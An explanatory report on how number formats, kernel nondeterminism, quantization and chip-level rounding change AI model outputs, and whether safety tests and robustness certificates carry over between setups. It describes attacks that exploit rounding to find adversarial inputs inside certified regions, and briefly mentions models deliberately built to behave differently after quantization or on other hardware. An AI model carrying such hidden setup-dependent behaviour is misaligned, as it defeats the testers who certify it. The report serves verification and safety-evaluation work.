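# How numerical precision, nondeterminism and hardware change AI models, and whether safety results carry over

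## Background: how computers round numbers and why two runs of one model differ

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Training adjusts the weights. Running the trained model, called inference, takes billions of multiplications and additions for every word or so of an answer. Computers do almost all of this arithmetic at limited precision, so nearly every step rounds its result slightly. The size and direction of these roundings depend on the number format, the chip, the kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication), the software that serves the model, and how many requests that software handles at once. Together, these make up the model's numerical setup.

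The same weights and the same prompt can produce different text on two setups. This is usually harmless, but it matters for AI safety because developers and outside testers establish a property on one setup and the public often uses the model on another. The property might be that a model refuses to help with weapons, or that a small change to an image cannot alter a classifier's output. Whether it still holds on the second setup depends on how large the numerical differences are and how close the model is to making a different decision. Fairly basic arithmetic explains much of both.

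### How a computer stores a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold an exponent, which sets the power of two, and the rest hold a fraction, which supplies the digits. In its white paper on floating-point arithmetic, NVIDIA gives the example of −192, which equals −1 × 2^7 × 1.5. The digit before the point is always 1, except in the very smallest numbers, so the format stores only the .5. Extra exponent bits widen the range of numbers the format can store, and extra fraction bits shrink the gap between one storable number and the next.

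| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 and 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0078 |
| FP8, type E4M3 | 4 and 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8, type E5M2 | 5 and 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP4, type E2M1 (in MXFP4 and NVFP4) | 2 and 1 | 6, times a shared scale | 0.5, times the scale |

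BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent and fewer for the fraction. Google's Brain research group developed BF16, which has the same range as FP32 in half the space, according to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*. However, its steps are eight times coarser than FP16's. *What is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) attributes the design to the view that neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to that of the fraction. In *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)*, Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues (2023) defined two FP8 formats for a group of chip and cloud companies. These formats involve the same trade-off between range and precision, but in 8 bits.

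A four-bit number has only sixteen possible codes. In FP4 they represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. Real weights do not fit these few values, so neighbouring numbers share a scale, a single factor that multiplies every number in the group. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines MXFP4, in which 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, the format in NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), uses groups of 16 and stores each group's scale in FP8, with a further FP32 scale for the whole array. Including the group scales, MXFP4 needs 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 needs 4.5.

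The steps in any floating-point format grow with the number. In BF16 the spacing near a weight w is

2^(floor(log2|w|) − 7),

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. Near w = 0.02 the spacing is 2^(−13), about 0.00012. Near 300 it is 2. A training update smaller than half the spacing leaves a BF16 weight exactly where it was, which is why training software usually keeps a second, high-precision copy, the master weights, and applies the updates there.

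### Why the order of additions matters

When the exact result of an addition falls between two storable numbers, the usual rule picks the nearer one, and in a tie the one whose last bit is 0. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even numbers. So 256 + 1 = 257 is a tie, and it rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 does the same again:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the way numbers are grouped can change their total. This happens even with small numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. One order gives exactly 1, and another gives the next representable number above 1. In FP32, both orders produce the same bits. Neither BF16 result is a malfunction. In an example from NVIDIA, every operation follows IEEE 754, the standard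 for floating-point arithmetic, and the two totals still differ.

Neural networks compute many long sums. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a dot product: the kernel multiplies two lists of perhaps thousands of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. The attention layers of a language model, which relate each word to the earlier ones, also contain such sums. Engineers call these sums reductions. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI, has thousands of arithmetic units, and keeping a single running total would leave nearly all of them idle. Kernels therefore split a long sum into parts, add up the parts at the same time and combine the partial results at the end. Each way of splitting the sum groups the additions differently, so the rounded result may differ too.

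How a sum is split depends mostly on what runs fastest. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common case. Serving software processes requests in batches, and when a batch is small the matrices have too few rows to keep the GPU busy, so the kernel splits each dot product to create more parallel work. With a larger batch it may split differently or not at all. The split also depends on the GPU model, because the libraries that supply the kernels select them by rules specific to each chip. Some software instead times several candidates on the GPU in use and keeps the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran one such search on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and it chose the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single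 GPU changed the winner for one of the nine shapes, because the timings ranked near-equal candidates in a different order. Spreading a model over more GPUs also regroups the sums, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses that problem.

Written standards do not eliminate differences between chips. The MX specification (Rouhani and colleagues) leaves the internal precision and order of operations of a dot product to the chipmaker, so two compliant chips can return different sums. Hardware tests have measured such differences between real chips. The FP8 specification covers storage and conversion but excludes arithmetic. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) describes the IEEE's standard for machine-learning formats, which was still a draft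 in June 2026.

### Quantization: rounding the weights themselves

Quantization permanently changes a model's weights to make the model smaller and faster, whereas reordering a sum leaves them unchanged. For example, a group might contain four weights, 0.42, −0.19, 0.05 and −0.02. (Groups in the 4-bit formats above hold 16 or 32.) A simple scheme uses the sixteen whole numbers from −8 to 7 as levels. The quantizing tool sets the scale so that the largest weight falls on level 7, which here gives 0.42 / 7 = 0.06. It then divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest level and stores that level. Multiplying a stored level by 0.06 gives an approximation of the original weight.

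MXFP4 also scales the numbers and then rounds them, using its own unevenly spaced grid. The scale must be a power of two, and the specification's rule gives 0.0625 for this group.

| Original weight | Whole-number level | Recovered (scale 0.06) | Error | Recovered in MXFP4 (scale 0.0625) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.045 |
| −0.19 | −3 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.1875 | +0.0025 |
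| 0.05 | 1 | 0.06 | +0.01 | 0.0625 | +0.0125 |
| −0.02 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 | −0.03125 | −0.01125 |

With whole-number levels, the error is at most half a step, or 0.03. That is small relative to the largest weight, but the smallest weight rounds to zero. One outlier makes the rounding much less accurate. If the first weight were 4.2, the scale would be 0.6 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Small groups limit how many weights an outlier affects. In the MXFP4 column, the largest weight has the largest error because 0.42 is above the grid's maximum (6 × 0.0625 = 0.375) and the recipe clips it. NVFP4's FP8 scale can usually be set closer to the ideal value for the group.

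The two schemes have produced different weights from the same original, and both versions would be labelled "4-bit". A build is a version of the model with its weights in a particular format, made by a particular tool. Testing one build gives direct evidence about that build only.

### Where the arithmetic can change in a model's life

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, and a single training run mixes number formats. For its NVFP4 report, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most matrix multiplications ran in FP4, but about 16% of the linear layers (the layers that do most of the multiplying) stayed in BF16. The master weights were in FP32, and so were the weight gradients, which the training software uses to compute each update. Where several GPUs shared the work of a single layer, they summed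 their partial results in BF16. NVIDIA also evaluated the trained model in BF16, so the report's scores are for a model running at 16 bits, not 4.

Developers next fine-tune the model, which is usually how they teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They may do this on different hardware and in a different number format. To release the model, they convert the master weights to the release format, often BF16, which rounds each weight. The result can also depend on the chip. According to Google Cloud's documentation, conversion on Google's TPUs turns the tiniest numbers (subnormals) into zero. After release, anyone who has the weights can quantize them with a tool of their choice.

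The last step is serving, in which an inference engine such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp loads the build, selects kernels, groups requests into batches and determines how each conversation's cache of intermediate results is stored. Weights can be stored in one format and multiplied in another. As Cooper and colleagues note, many systems that store weights at 4 bits expand them to 16 bits inside the kernel before multiplying, while NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can multiply FP4 numbers directly. A developer who runs safety tests on the BF16 export is testing the model before two of the steps that can change its numbers.

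### Chosen randomness, nondeterminism and differences between setups

People tend to call all variation in a model's output "randomness". It has several origins, and they call for different remedies.

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. Chatbots normally draw the next token at random from those probabilities. A seed fixes the sequence of random draws. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, avoids random draws by always taking the token with the highest logit. Training also uses deliberate randomness, in the starting weights and the order of the data, and seeds control that too.

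Run-to-run nondeterminism means that the same computation on the same machine returns different bits from one run to the next. The classic cause is atomic addition, in which many parallel threads each add to a shared total as they finish, so the order of the additions depends on timing. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, shuffled lists of a million double-precision numbers and found that the sums changed by up to about 4 × 10^(−13). This difference is tiny, but training repeats such sums many times and can amplify it. The paper also gives parallel summation methods that combine the parts in a fixed order and return exactly the same result each time. The problem affects more than one vendor. AMD's *rocThrust bitwise reproducibility* lists functions that need a special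 deterministic mode to return identical floating-point results on every run.

The remaining kind is deterministic. Each of two setups gives the same result every time, but the two results differ. According to the documentation for CCCL, NVIDIA's library of parallel building blocks, a programmer can choose one of three levels of reproducibility for a sum: no guarantee, the same bits on every run, or the same bits on every GPU. The second level is the default, and it holds only for the same input, launch configuration and GPU.

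Much of the apparent randomness of a chatbot at temperature zero is of this deterministic kind. According to Gond and colleagues, the kernels that language models use at inference avoid atomic reductions, so a request in a batch of a given size is computed the same way each time, but the batch size changes with traffic. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) classes the resulting variation as "unintentional" nondeterminism, along with the variation that arises when a service sends successive requests to different GPUs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, instead describe a small set of arithmetic paths. No token choice changed when they ran each input alone twice, but a user cannot control which path a request takes.

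Fixing the seed removes only the deliberate randomness. Repeating a test a hundred times on one machine exposes run-to-run nondeterminism, but it does not reveal a deterministic difference between the test setup and the one the public will use, and averaging the hundred runs does not remove that difference. Testers also have to rule out a changed input. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for one Llama model inserts the current date. In test runs that straddled midnight, outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs only because the date had changed.

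### When a small shift changes the answer: the margin rule

Rounding differences reach the logits as small shifts. Under greedy decoding most of them have no effect, because only the order of the top scores counts. Suppose the leading token has a logit g higher than the runner-up, and that moving to another setup shifts each logit by at most d. At worst the leader falls by d and the runner-up rises by d, so the gap shrinks to g − 2d. The choice can therefore change only if

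g ≤ 2d.

Lower-ranked tokens start from a larger gap, so the same inequality covers them. A gap below 2d means the order can change, but it may well stay the same, since both logits often move in the same direction.

In one BF16 run recorded by Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another setup, at the same point in the same reply, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap in the first run was ln(49.75 / 43.91), or about 0.125. If the logits were between 8 and 16, the spacing formula gives BF16 steps of 0.0625. With d equal to one step, 2d is 0.125, so lowering the logit for "know" by one step and raising the logit for "have" by one step would make the two tokens equally likely, which is very close to the second run's result. FP16 steps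 in that range are 0.0078, so 2d would be about 0.016 and the same one-step shifts would have left "know" well ahead.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's measurements on a small Qwen model fit this rule. The smallest non-zero logit shifts they saw were 0.0625 in BF16 and 0.0078 in FP16, as the formula predicts for logits of that size. In one of their FP16 tests, 62 of 32,640 token choices flipped. All 62 had a gap below 0.05, though only 4.3% of all choices had a gap that small.

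Gaps are usually far wider than that. Cooper and colleagues report median gaps between 4 and 19, depending on the model. Yet about 1% of positions had a gap under 0.1, or about ten in a thousand-token reply. They also found that, for small shifts, the share of positions at risk is roughly proportional to the size of the shift. Ten times more precision therefore gives about ten times fewer flips, and only exact agreement eliminates them. Quantization alters the weights, which shifts every logit, so its d is usually much larger than that of a reordered sum.

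The margin rule applies to greedy decoding. When the software samples, a shift in the probabilities can change which token a given random draw selects, even when the gap between the top two tokens is wide. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds this effect negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

One changed token usually leads to others, because each token a language model generates becomes part of the input for the next. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the other candidates included "'m" and "'ve", so the sentence had presumably just begun with "I". One reply then continues from "I know" and the other from "I have", and the difference in text, rather than rounding, determines how much all later logits differ. If one of two nearly tied tokens begins a refusal and the other begins an answer, the replies can differ in whether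 the model refuses, which is what a safety test is meant to detect. Gond and colleagues compared 512-token replies from a Llama model run one request at a time with replies to the same prompts under changing batches. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched exactly. After the first mismatch, most requests had close to zero matching tokens before the next mismatch.

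## Mathematical proofs: does a certified network stay certified when it is deployed?

A mathematical proof is the strongest guarantee available for a neural network because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. It is also very sensitive to the numerical setup, because it applies to one exactly defined function, and a network that rounds differently computes a different function, even if the two almost always agree.

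Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier gives every possible class a score and outputs the class with the highest one. Sometimes a change too small for a person to notice is enough to change the class, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Searching for adversarial examples without finding any does not show that there are none. A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove it. For a network f, an image x and a distance ε, it tries to establish that

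for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f gives x′ the same class as x.

Some verifiers measure distance by the largest change to any one pixel, and others by the straight-line distance across all pixels together. If the proof succeeds, the image has a certificate with radius ε.

Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example. It usually turns the network into equations and inequalities and passes them to a general-purpose solver, which can be very slow. An incomplete verifier works with a larger, simpler set that contains every score the network could produce. If the same class has the highest score everywhere in that set, the verifier certifies the image. Otherwise it gives no answer, although the image may still be robust.

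Lipschitz certification is a fast incomplete method. It computes L, the most that one class's lead over another can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the top class leads every other class by more than Lε, changing the input by ε cannot change the predicted class. This is the margin rule again, applied to a change of input instead of a change of setup.

### The verifier's rounding and the network's rounding

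Most verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Rounding can make a certificate false in two ways. The verifier may make rounding errors that invalidate its proof. The deployed network also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked a complete verifier called MIPVerify, whose solver works in 64-bit floating point (FP64). They trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and took 32 certified images from each dataset. They dimmed each image until the verifier only just certified it, then made tiny random changes to the nearby image that came closest to changing class. They repeated this for five ways of computing the network's convolution layers in the machine-learning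 library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example inside the region that the verifier had certified as free of them.

Of the 82 failures, 32 came from Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, which failed in half of its 64 cases. The other four implementations failed in 8 to 18 cases each. All five used the same weights and verifier, so the differences came from the arithmetic of the running network. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of both kinds of rounding. Its failure rate of about a quarter applies only to images that the attackers had moved to the edge of certification.

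Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, focused on rounding in the calculation of the certificate. For a linear two-class classifier with weights w and offset b, the exact safe radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. A computer may round this quotient up, which leaves a thin shell of inputs that are certified but not safe. When they also measured the size of their changes to the input in ordinary floating point, their attacks broke over 50% of certificates for random linear classifiers and up to 15% for an MNIST neural network. When they instead used a strict upper bound on the size of each change, the rates were lower but still above zero.

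Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety allowance from every radius does not work in general, because the error grows with the number of features and operations. In some cases they could still find attacks within a radius reduced by 0.1. They instead use interval arithmetic, in which the program computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity, always rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. The true radius then cannot fall below the reported lower bound.

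### Why a perfect verifier does not solve the problem

A robustness certificate can be false for the running network even when the verifier makes no rounding errors. Tobler and colleagues built a Lipschitz certifier that computes with exact fractions, and they proved the program correct. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates from this certifier and found 30 for each of three image classifiers. The radii were tiny in FP32, from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, but rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009 when the same networks ran in FP16.

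Verifying at higher precision does not close this gap. It describes the idealized network more accurately, but the discrepancy is in the network that people run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Over the real numbers, the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks apply to the output of each neuron, provably never decreases as x increases. In FP32, however, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, so the theorem does not hold for the program.

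In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) distinguish a network from its interpretations. The same weights define a real-number function, an FP32 function and an 8-bit function, and a proof about one does not cover the others. In *How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) found that adding bits can destroy robustness as well as create it, so a certificate for the 8-bit version does not establish whether the network is robust at 6 or 10 bits.

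A made-up classifier with two classes, A and B, shows how this can happen. B's score is always 258. A's score is 256 plus three inputs, each 1.25, and an attacker may change each input by up to 0.25. In exact arithmetic, A scores 259.75 without an attack and 259 at worst, when the attacker lowers all three inputs to 1. A always wins by at least 1, so a perfect verifier would issue a certificate.

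Now the classifier runs in BF16. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even numbers. One setup sums the three inputs and then adds 256, while the other starts from 256 and adds the inputs one at a time.

| Arithmetic | A's score, inputs at 1.25 | A's score, inputs at 1 | Does A always beat B's 258? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 259.75 | 259 | Yes |
| BF16, inputs added first | 260 | 260 | Yes |
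| BF16, one at a time from 256 | 262 | 256 | No |

In the last row, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 three times, and B wins. The two setups differ by 4 at that input, but the certified margin was only 1. A test on the original inputs would have missed the problem because A wins on those inputs in both setups.

### Worst cases and ordinary networks

To see how much this matters for ordinary networks, Murray also looked for false certificates among unmodified test images, at the radii normally used for these classifiers, such as 0.3 for MNIST. An attack program searched the region around each certified image for another 8-bit image that the FP32 network would classify differently. It found none for any of the three networks. The search could have missed some, but there are probably few to find, because rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the check by a wide margin.

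Research that Murray reviews also shows that a model can be deliberately built to behave differently after quantization or on other hardware. One such model is enough to disprove the general claim that a network verified on one setup is safe on all of them, so anyone who receives weights from an untrusted source needs evidence from the setup they will actually use. These models can't be used to estimate how often ordinary models differ, because their builders chose the weights to produce the difference. That estimate requires a sample of models that nobody designed to fail, such as the ordinary quantized builds that safety audits have compared.

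### Putting the rounding into the proof

One reply is to prove the property for the rounded network. Simply using a larger L will not do it. Rounding can move a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no limit per unit of distance can contain it. Murray therefore keeps L for the idealized network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. The program certifies an input only if, for every competing class,

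m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here m is the lead that the running network computes at the input x. Rounding may have inflated that lead by up to E₁, and may reduce the lead at another input in the region by up to E₂.

The program computes both allowances layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by at most roughly the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input. It also adds its own rounding error, which depends on the size of the numbers passing through and on n × u, where n is the number of terms in each sum and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In FP32 u is 2^(−24), and in FP16 it is 2^(−11). A further check rules out numbers too large for the format.

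In the made-up classifier, each of the three additions can be wrong by at most 1, so E₁ and E₂ are both 3. The exact lead can fall by 0.75. For the one-at-a-time setup, the check gives 4 − 0.75 − 6 = −2.75, and the program correctly withholds the certificate. For the other setup, the check gives 2 − 0.75 − 6 = −4.75, so the program withholds the certificate even though A always wins. The allowance must cover the worst possible rounding, so some robust inputs are not certified.

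Murray's error bound holds for any order of additions, so one certificate covers many kernels and batch sizes, provided that every operation rounds in the assumed format and in the standard way. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, violates this condition by replacing the very smallest FP32 numbers with zero, and that it offers no supported way to turn this off. Murray therefore used a different program for the experiments and extended the theory in an appendix to cover this behaviour.

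Murray measured the loss on six networks running in FP32. The percentages below are the shares of test inputs that were certified. For the measured version, the program also runs the network in FP64 before deployment and uses the results to replace some of the worst-case assumptions.

| Task | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements | Milliseconds per input, without measurements |
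|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 2.0 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% | 5.7 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 4.1 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 3.5 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% | 7.7 |

The loss is large only for CIFAR-10. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses just over one percentage point, so hidden-layer size does not explain the difference. CIFAR-10 images have many more input values, which makes the inputs, and the rounding errors they produce, large relative to the small radius being certified. Size does have some effect, since the loss rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points when Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer. In FP16, the method certified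 nothing.

Other methods that account for rounding have lost more results or been tested on smaller networks. ERAN, an earlier verification tool, tracks rounding through each product in its analysis. On four of five image networks, it kept only 1.3% to 70% of the results it achieved with rounding ignored, even though Murray deliberately undercounted its FP32 errors. Mixed-integer solvers, the kind that Jia and Rinard attacked, can also give sound answers if they bound both their own rounding and the network's. Murray describes one such verifier, FMIPVerify, whose published tests used images of 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in the table.

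The most direct approach is to verify the network's exact bit-level arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues proved that this is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks, which use whole-number arithmetic. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder than verifying an idealized network, which is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues also made existing methods up to a thousand times faster, but on small networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned a correct result for 11% and an incorrect one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

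Alternatively, developers can change the network so that rounding has no effect. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights to multiples of one fixed step and activations (the numbers passed between layers) to multiples of another. If the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of that product recovers the exact answer on every implementation. Fewer researchers have worked on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones. For ordinary networks, Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations each verifier's results apply to.

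### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a network using only its outputs. A program adds random noise to an image many times, typically 100,000, and picks the class that the network returns most often. If σ is the size of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of how often the network returns that class, the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The method works because noisy copies of one image could nearly all have come from a slightly different image, so the results for the first image limit how much the results for the second can differ.

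Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that floating-point addition can almost eliminate this overlap. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, rounding makes some results impossible, and the original value determines which ones. One value gives little information about the original image, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. For suitably chosen pairs of nearly identical images, the chance that a noisy copy of one could also be a noisy copy of the other was at most about two in ten million. Voráček and Hein built a simple classifier that exploits these rounding effects. Standard smoothing certified it to a radius of 1.26, but the class changed at an input 0.82 away.

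Their correction removes the addition by drawing each noisy pixel directly from a finite list of whole-number values, using probabilities calculated beforehand to very high precision. The constructed classifier then receives a radius of 0.6, which is correct. If the program reuses the same noise for every image, the correction adds little time, with each CIFAR-10 image taking 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. For ordinary networks, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified at each radius changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so there was no sign that the standard method had been giving them false certificates.

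Because smoothing treats the network as a black box, the votes include the effects of any rounding inside it. A developer can therefore certify a deployed network in any format by collecting the votes on the deployment setup. Votes from a BF16 test server would not certify a 4-bit build. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, not to a single run, so the deployed system has to run the network many times on each input.

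### How far this is from language models

Verification methods that ignore rounding can now handle much larger networks than before. Murray cites Lipschitz certification of models with a billion parameters, and Manino and colleagues report that other verifiers handle more than a million neurons and that work on language models is under way. Murray's method, which accounts for rounding, covers only plain networks of fully connected layers, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters. Language models also contain normalization steps, connections that skip layers, and activation functions that introduce their own rounding. Murray expects each of these to add a term to the bound but has not yet included them.

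Precision is a greater obstacle. The error bound becomes useless once n × u reaches 1. For BF16, u is 2^(−8), so if every addition rounded to BF16, the bound would be useless for sums of 256 terms or more, and sums in language models are often thousands of terms long. Chips usually avoid such large errors by adding up products of 16-bit numbers in FP32, but the theory does not yet cover this or fused kernels, which combine several operations into one.

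The certified property would also have to change. The methods above prove precise mathematical statements, such as "the class stays the same within distance ε of this image". A refusal policy such as "the model refuses to help build a weapon, however the user asks" has no agreed mathematical form, and two requests with the same purpose may share hardly any words. None of these methods can therefore certify a refusal policy, even for a model running in exact arithmetic.

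## Tests of the hardware: how chips' arithmetic differs and what faulty chips do to training

Murray's certificates assume that every operation rounds in the standard way, but the matrix units that do most of a language model's arithmetic on modern GPUs do not. NVIDIA calls these units tensor cores and AMD calls them matrix cores. Neither company documents exactly how they round, so researchers have worked out the rules by experiment. Other researchers have studied defective chips that return wrong numbers without warning.

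A matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of low-precision numbers. For each entry of the result it computes

d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ,

where c is the running total from earlier blocks. Rounding after every addition, as IEEE 754 would require, takes extra circuitry. Most units therefore multiply exactly, find the largest term, shift the others to line up with it, and cut off any bits that stick out beyond a fixed width. They then add everything in one go and round the total once. The result depends on how many products the unit adds at once, how many bits it keeps and how it rounds at the end.

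### Probing a matrix unit with chosen numbers

Researchers work out these details by testing the unit with numbers that give different results on different designs. To find how many products it adds at once, they can set c to 1 and one product to 2^(−24), half the FP32 step above 1. They then try a second product of 2^(−24) in each of the other positions. If the unit adds the two small products together, they make a full step and the result is 1 + 2^(−23). If it handles them in separate blocks, each is lost when added to 1, and the result stays at 1. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) ran this test on AMD's MI300 chips. The result changed after the eighth position, so the unit adds eight products at a time.

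Shrinking the small products until they no longer affect the result shows how many bits the unit keeps. Choosing inputs whose exact total is halfway between two FP32 numbers shows how the unit rounds. Repeating the test with all the signs reversed distinguishes cutting off extra bits from rounding down, since the two treat negative numbers differently.

Tests like these find only the features that the testers thought to look for, so Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) added a second stage in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. They built a software model of each unit from the test results, compared it with the real chip on ten million random inputs, and corrected the model until every bit matched. They did this for eleven NVIDIA GPUs, from the V100 of 2017 to the recent B200. The AMD study used the same method.

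Random testing cannot cover every input, but it does give a bound. If N random inputs in a row match, then with confidence 1 − ε the chance of a mismatch on another such input is below about

ln(1/ε) / N.

For ten million matches and an ε of one in a million, the bound is about 1.4 in a million. It applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. For the MI300, only one of the two ways of drawing random inputs exposed mistakes in the software model.

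### How the chips differ

Suppose a matrix unit adds three products of FP16 numbers: 1 × 1, 2^(−12) × 2^(−11) and 2^(−12) × 2^(−12). The exact total is 1 + 2^(−23) + 2^(−24), which is one and a half FP32 steps above 1. NVIDIA's units drop the half step and return 1 + 2^(−23). AMD's units round to nearest, which rounds this tie up, and return 1 + 2^(−22).

The table applies the rules from the two studies to this total (sum A) and to two others. Sum B is 1 + 2^(−24) + 2^(−24), and sum C is 1 plus four products that each equal 2^(−25). Both are exactly one FP32 step above 1. The last three columns give each unit's answer as the number of FP32 steps above 1.

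| Chips | Products added at once (FP16) | Fraction bits kept | Final rounding to FP32 | Sum A (exact 1.5) | Sum B (exact 1) | Sum C (exact 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | cut off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | cut off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | cut off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | all | nearest | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AMD MI210, MI250 | 2, then pairs of pairs | 23 after each addition | nearest | 2 | 0 | 0 |
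| AMD MI300 | 8 | 24 | nearest | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No two rows contain the same three answers. A programmer can choose the order in which a kernel sends blocks to the matrix unit, but cannot control what happens inside it. Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can make small matrix products match across these devices. The strictest reproducibility level in NVIDIA's CCCL library gives identical sums on different GPUs by sorting the numbers into a fixed set of exponent ranges before adding them. But it covers only sums that the software carries out itself, outside the matrix units.

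Even on one chip, the arithmetic can depend on which instruction a kernel uses. The H100 has dedicated FP8 circuits that keep only 13 fraction bits. Khattak and Mikaitis found that another instruction converts FP8 matrices to FP16 and uses the FP16 circuits, which keep 25 fraction bits. The B200's dedicated FP8 circuits also keep 25, so moving an FP8 model from an H100 to a B200 can change its sums far more than moving an FP16 model would. On AMD's MI250, the instruction determines whether the chip adds BF16 products in groups of two or four. The MI250 also treats FP16 inputs below 2^(−14), about 0.00006, as zero, while the MI100 and MI300 use their actual values.

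In 16-bit models, a single difference of this kind rarely changes the result. BF16 steps are 65,536 times as wide as FP32 steps, so if two chips' totals differ by one FP32 step, they round to different BF16 values only about once in 65,536 cases. But a large language model computes hundreds of thousands of such values for every token, so a few will differ. Errors also build up over long sums. In simulated matrix multiplications, the B200 consistently had a larger error than the AMD chips, and the gap grew with the length of the sums. Khattak and colleagues attribute this to the final rounding, because cutting off extra digits always moves a number towards zero, while rounding to nearest can move it either way.

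### Where the published accounts disagree

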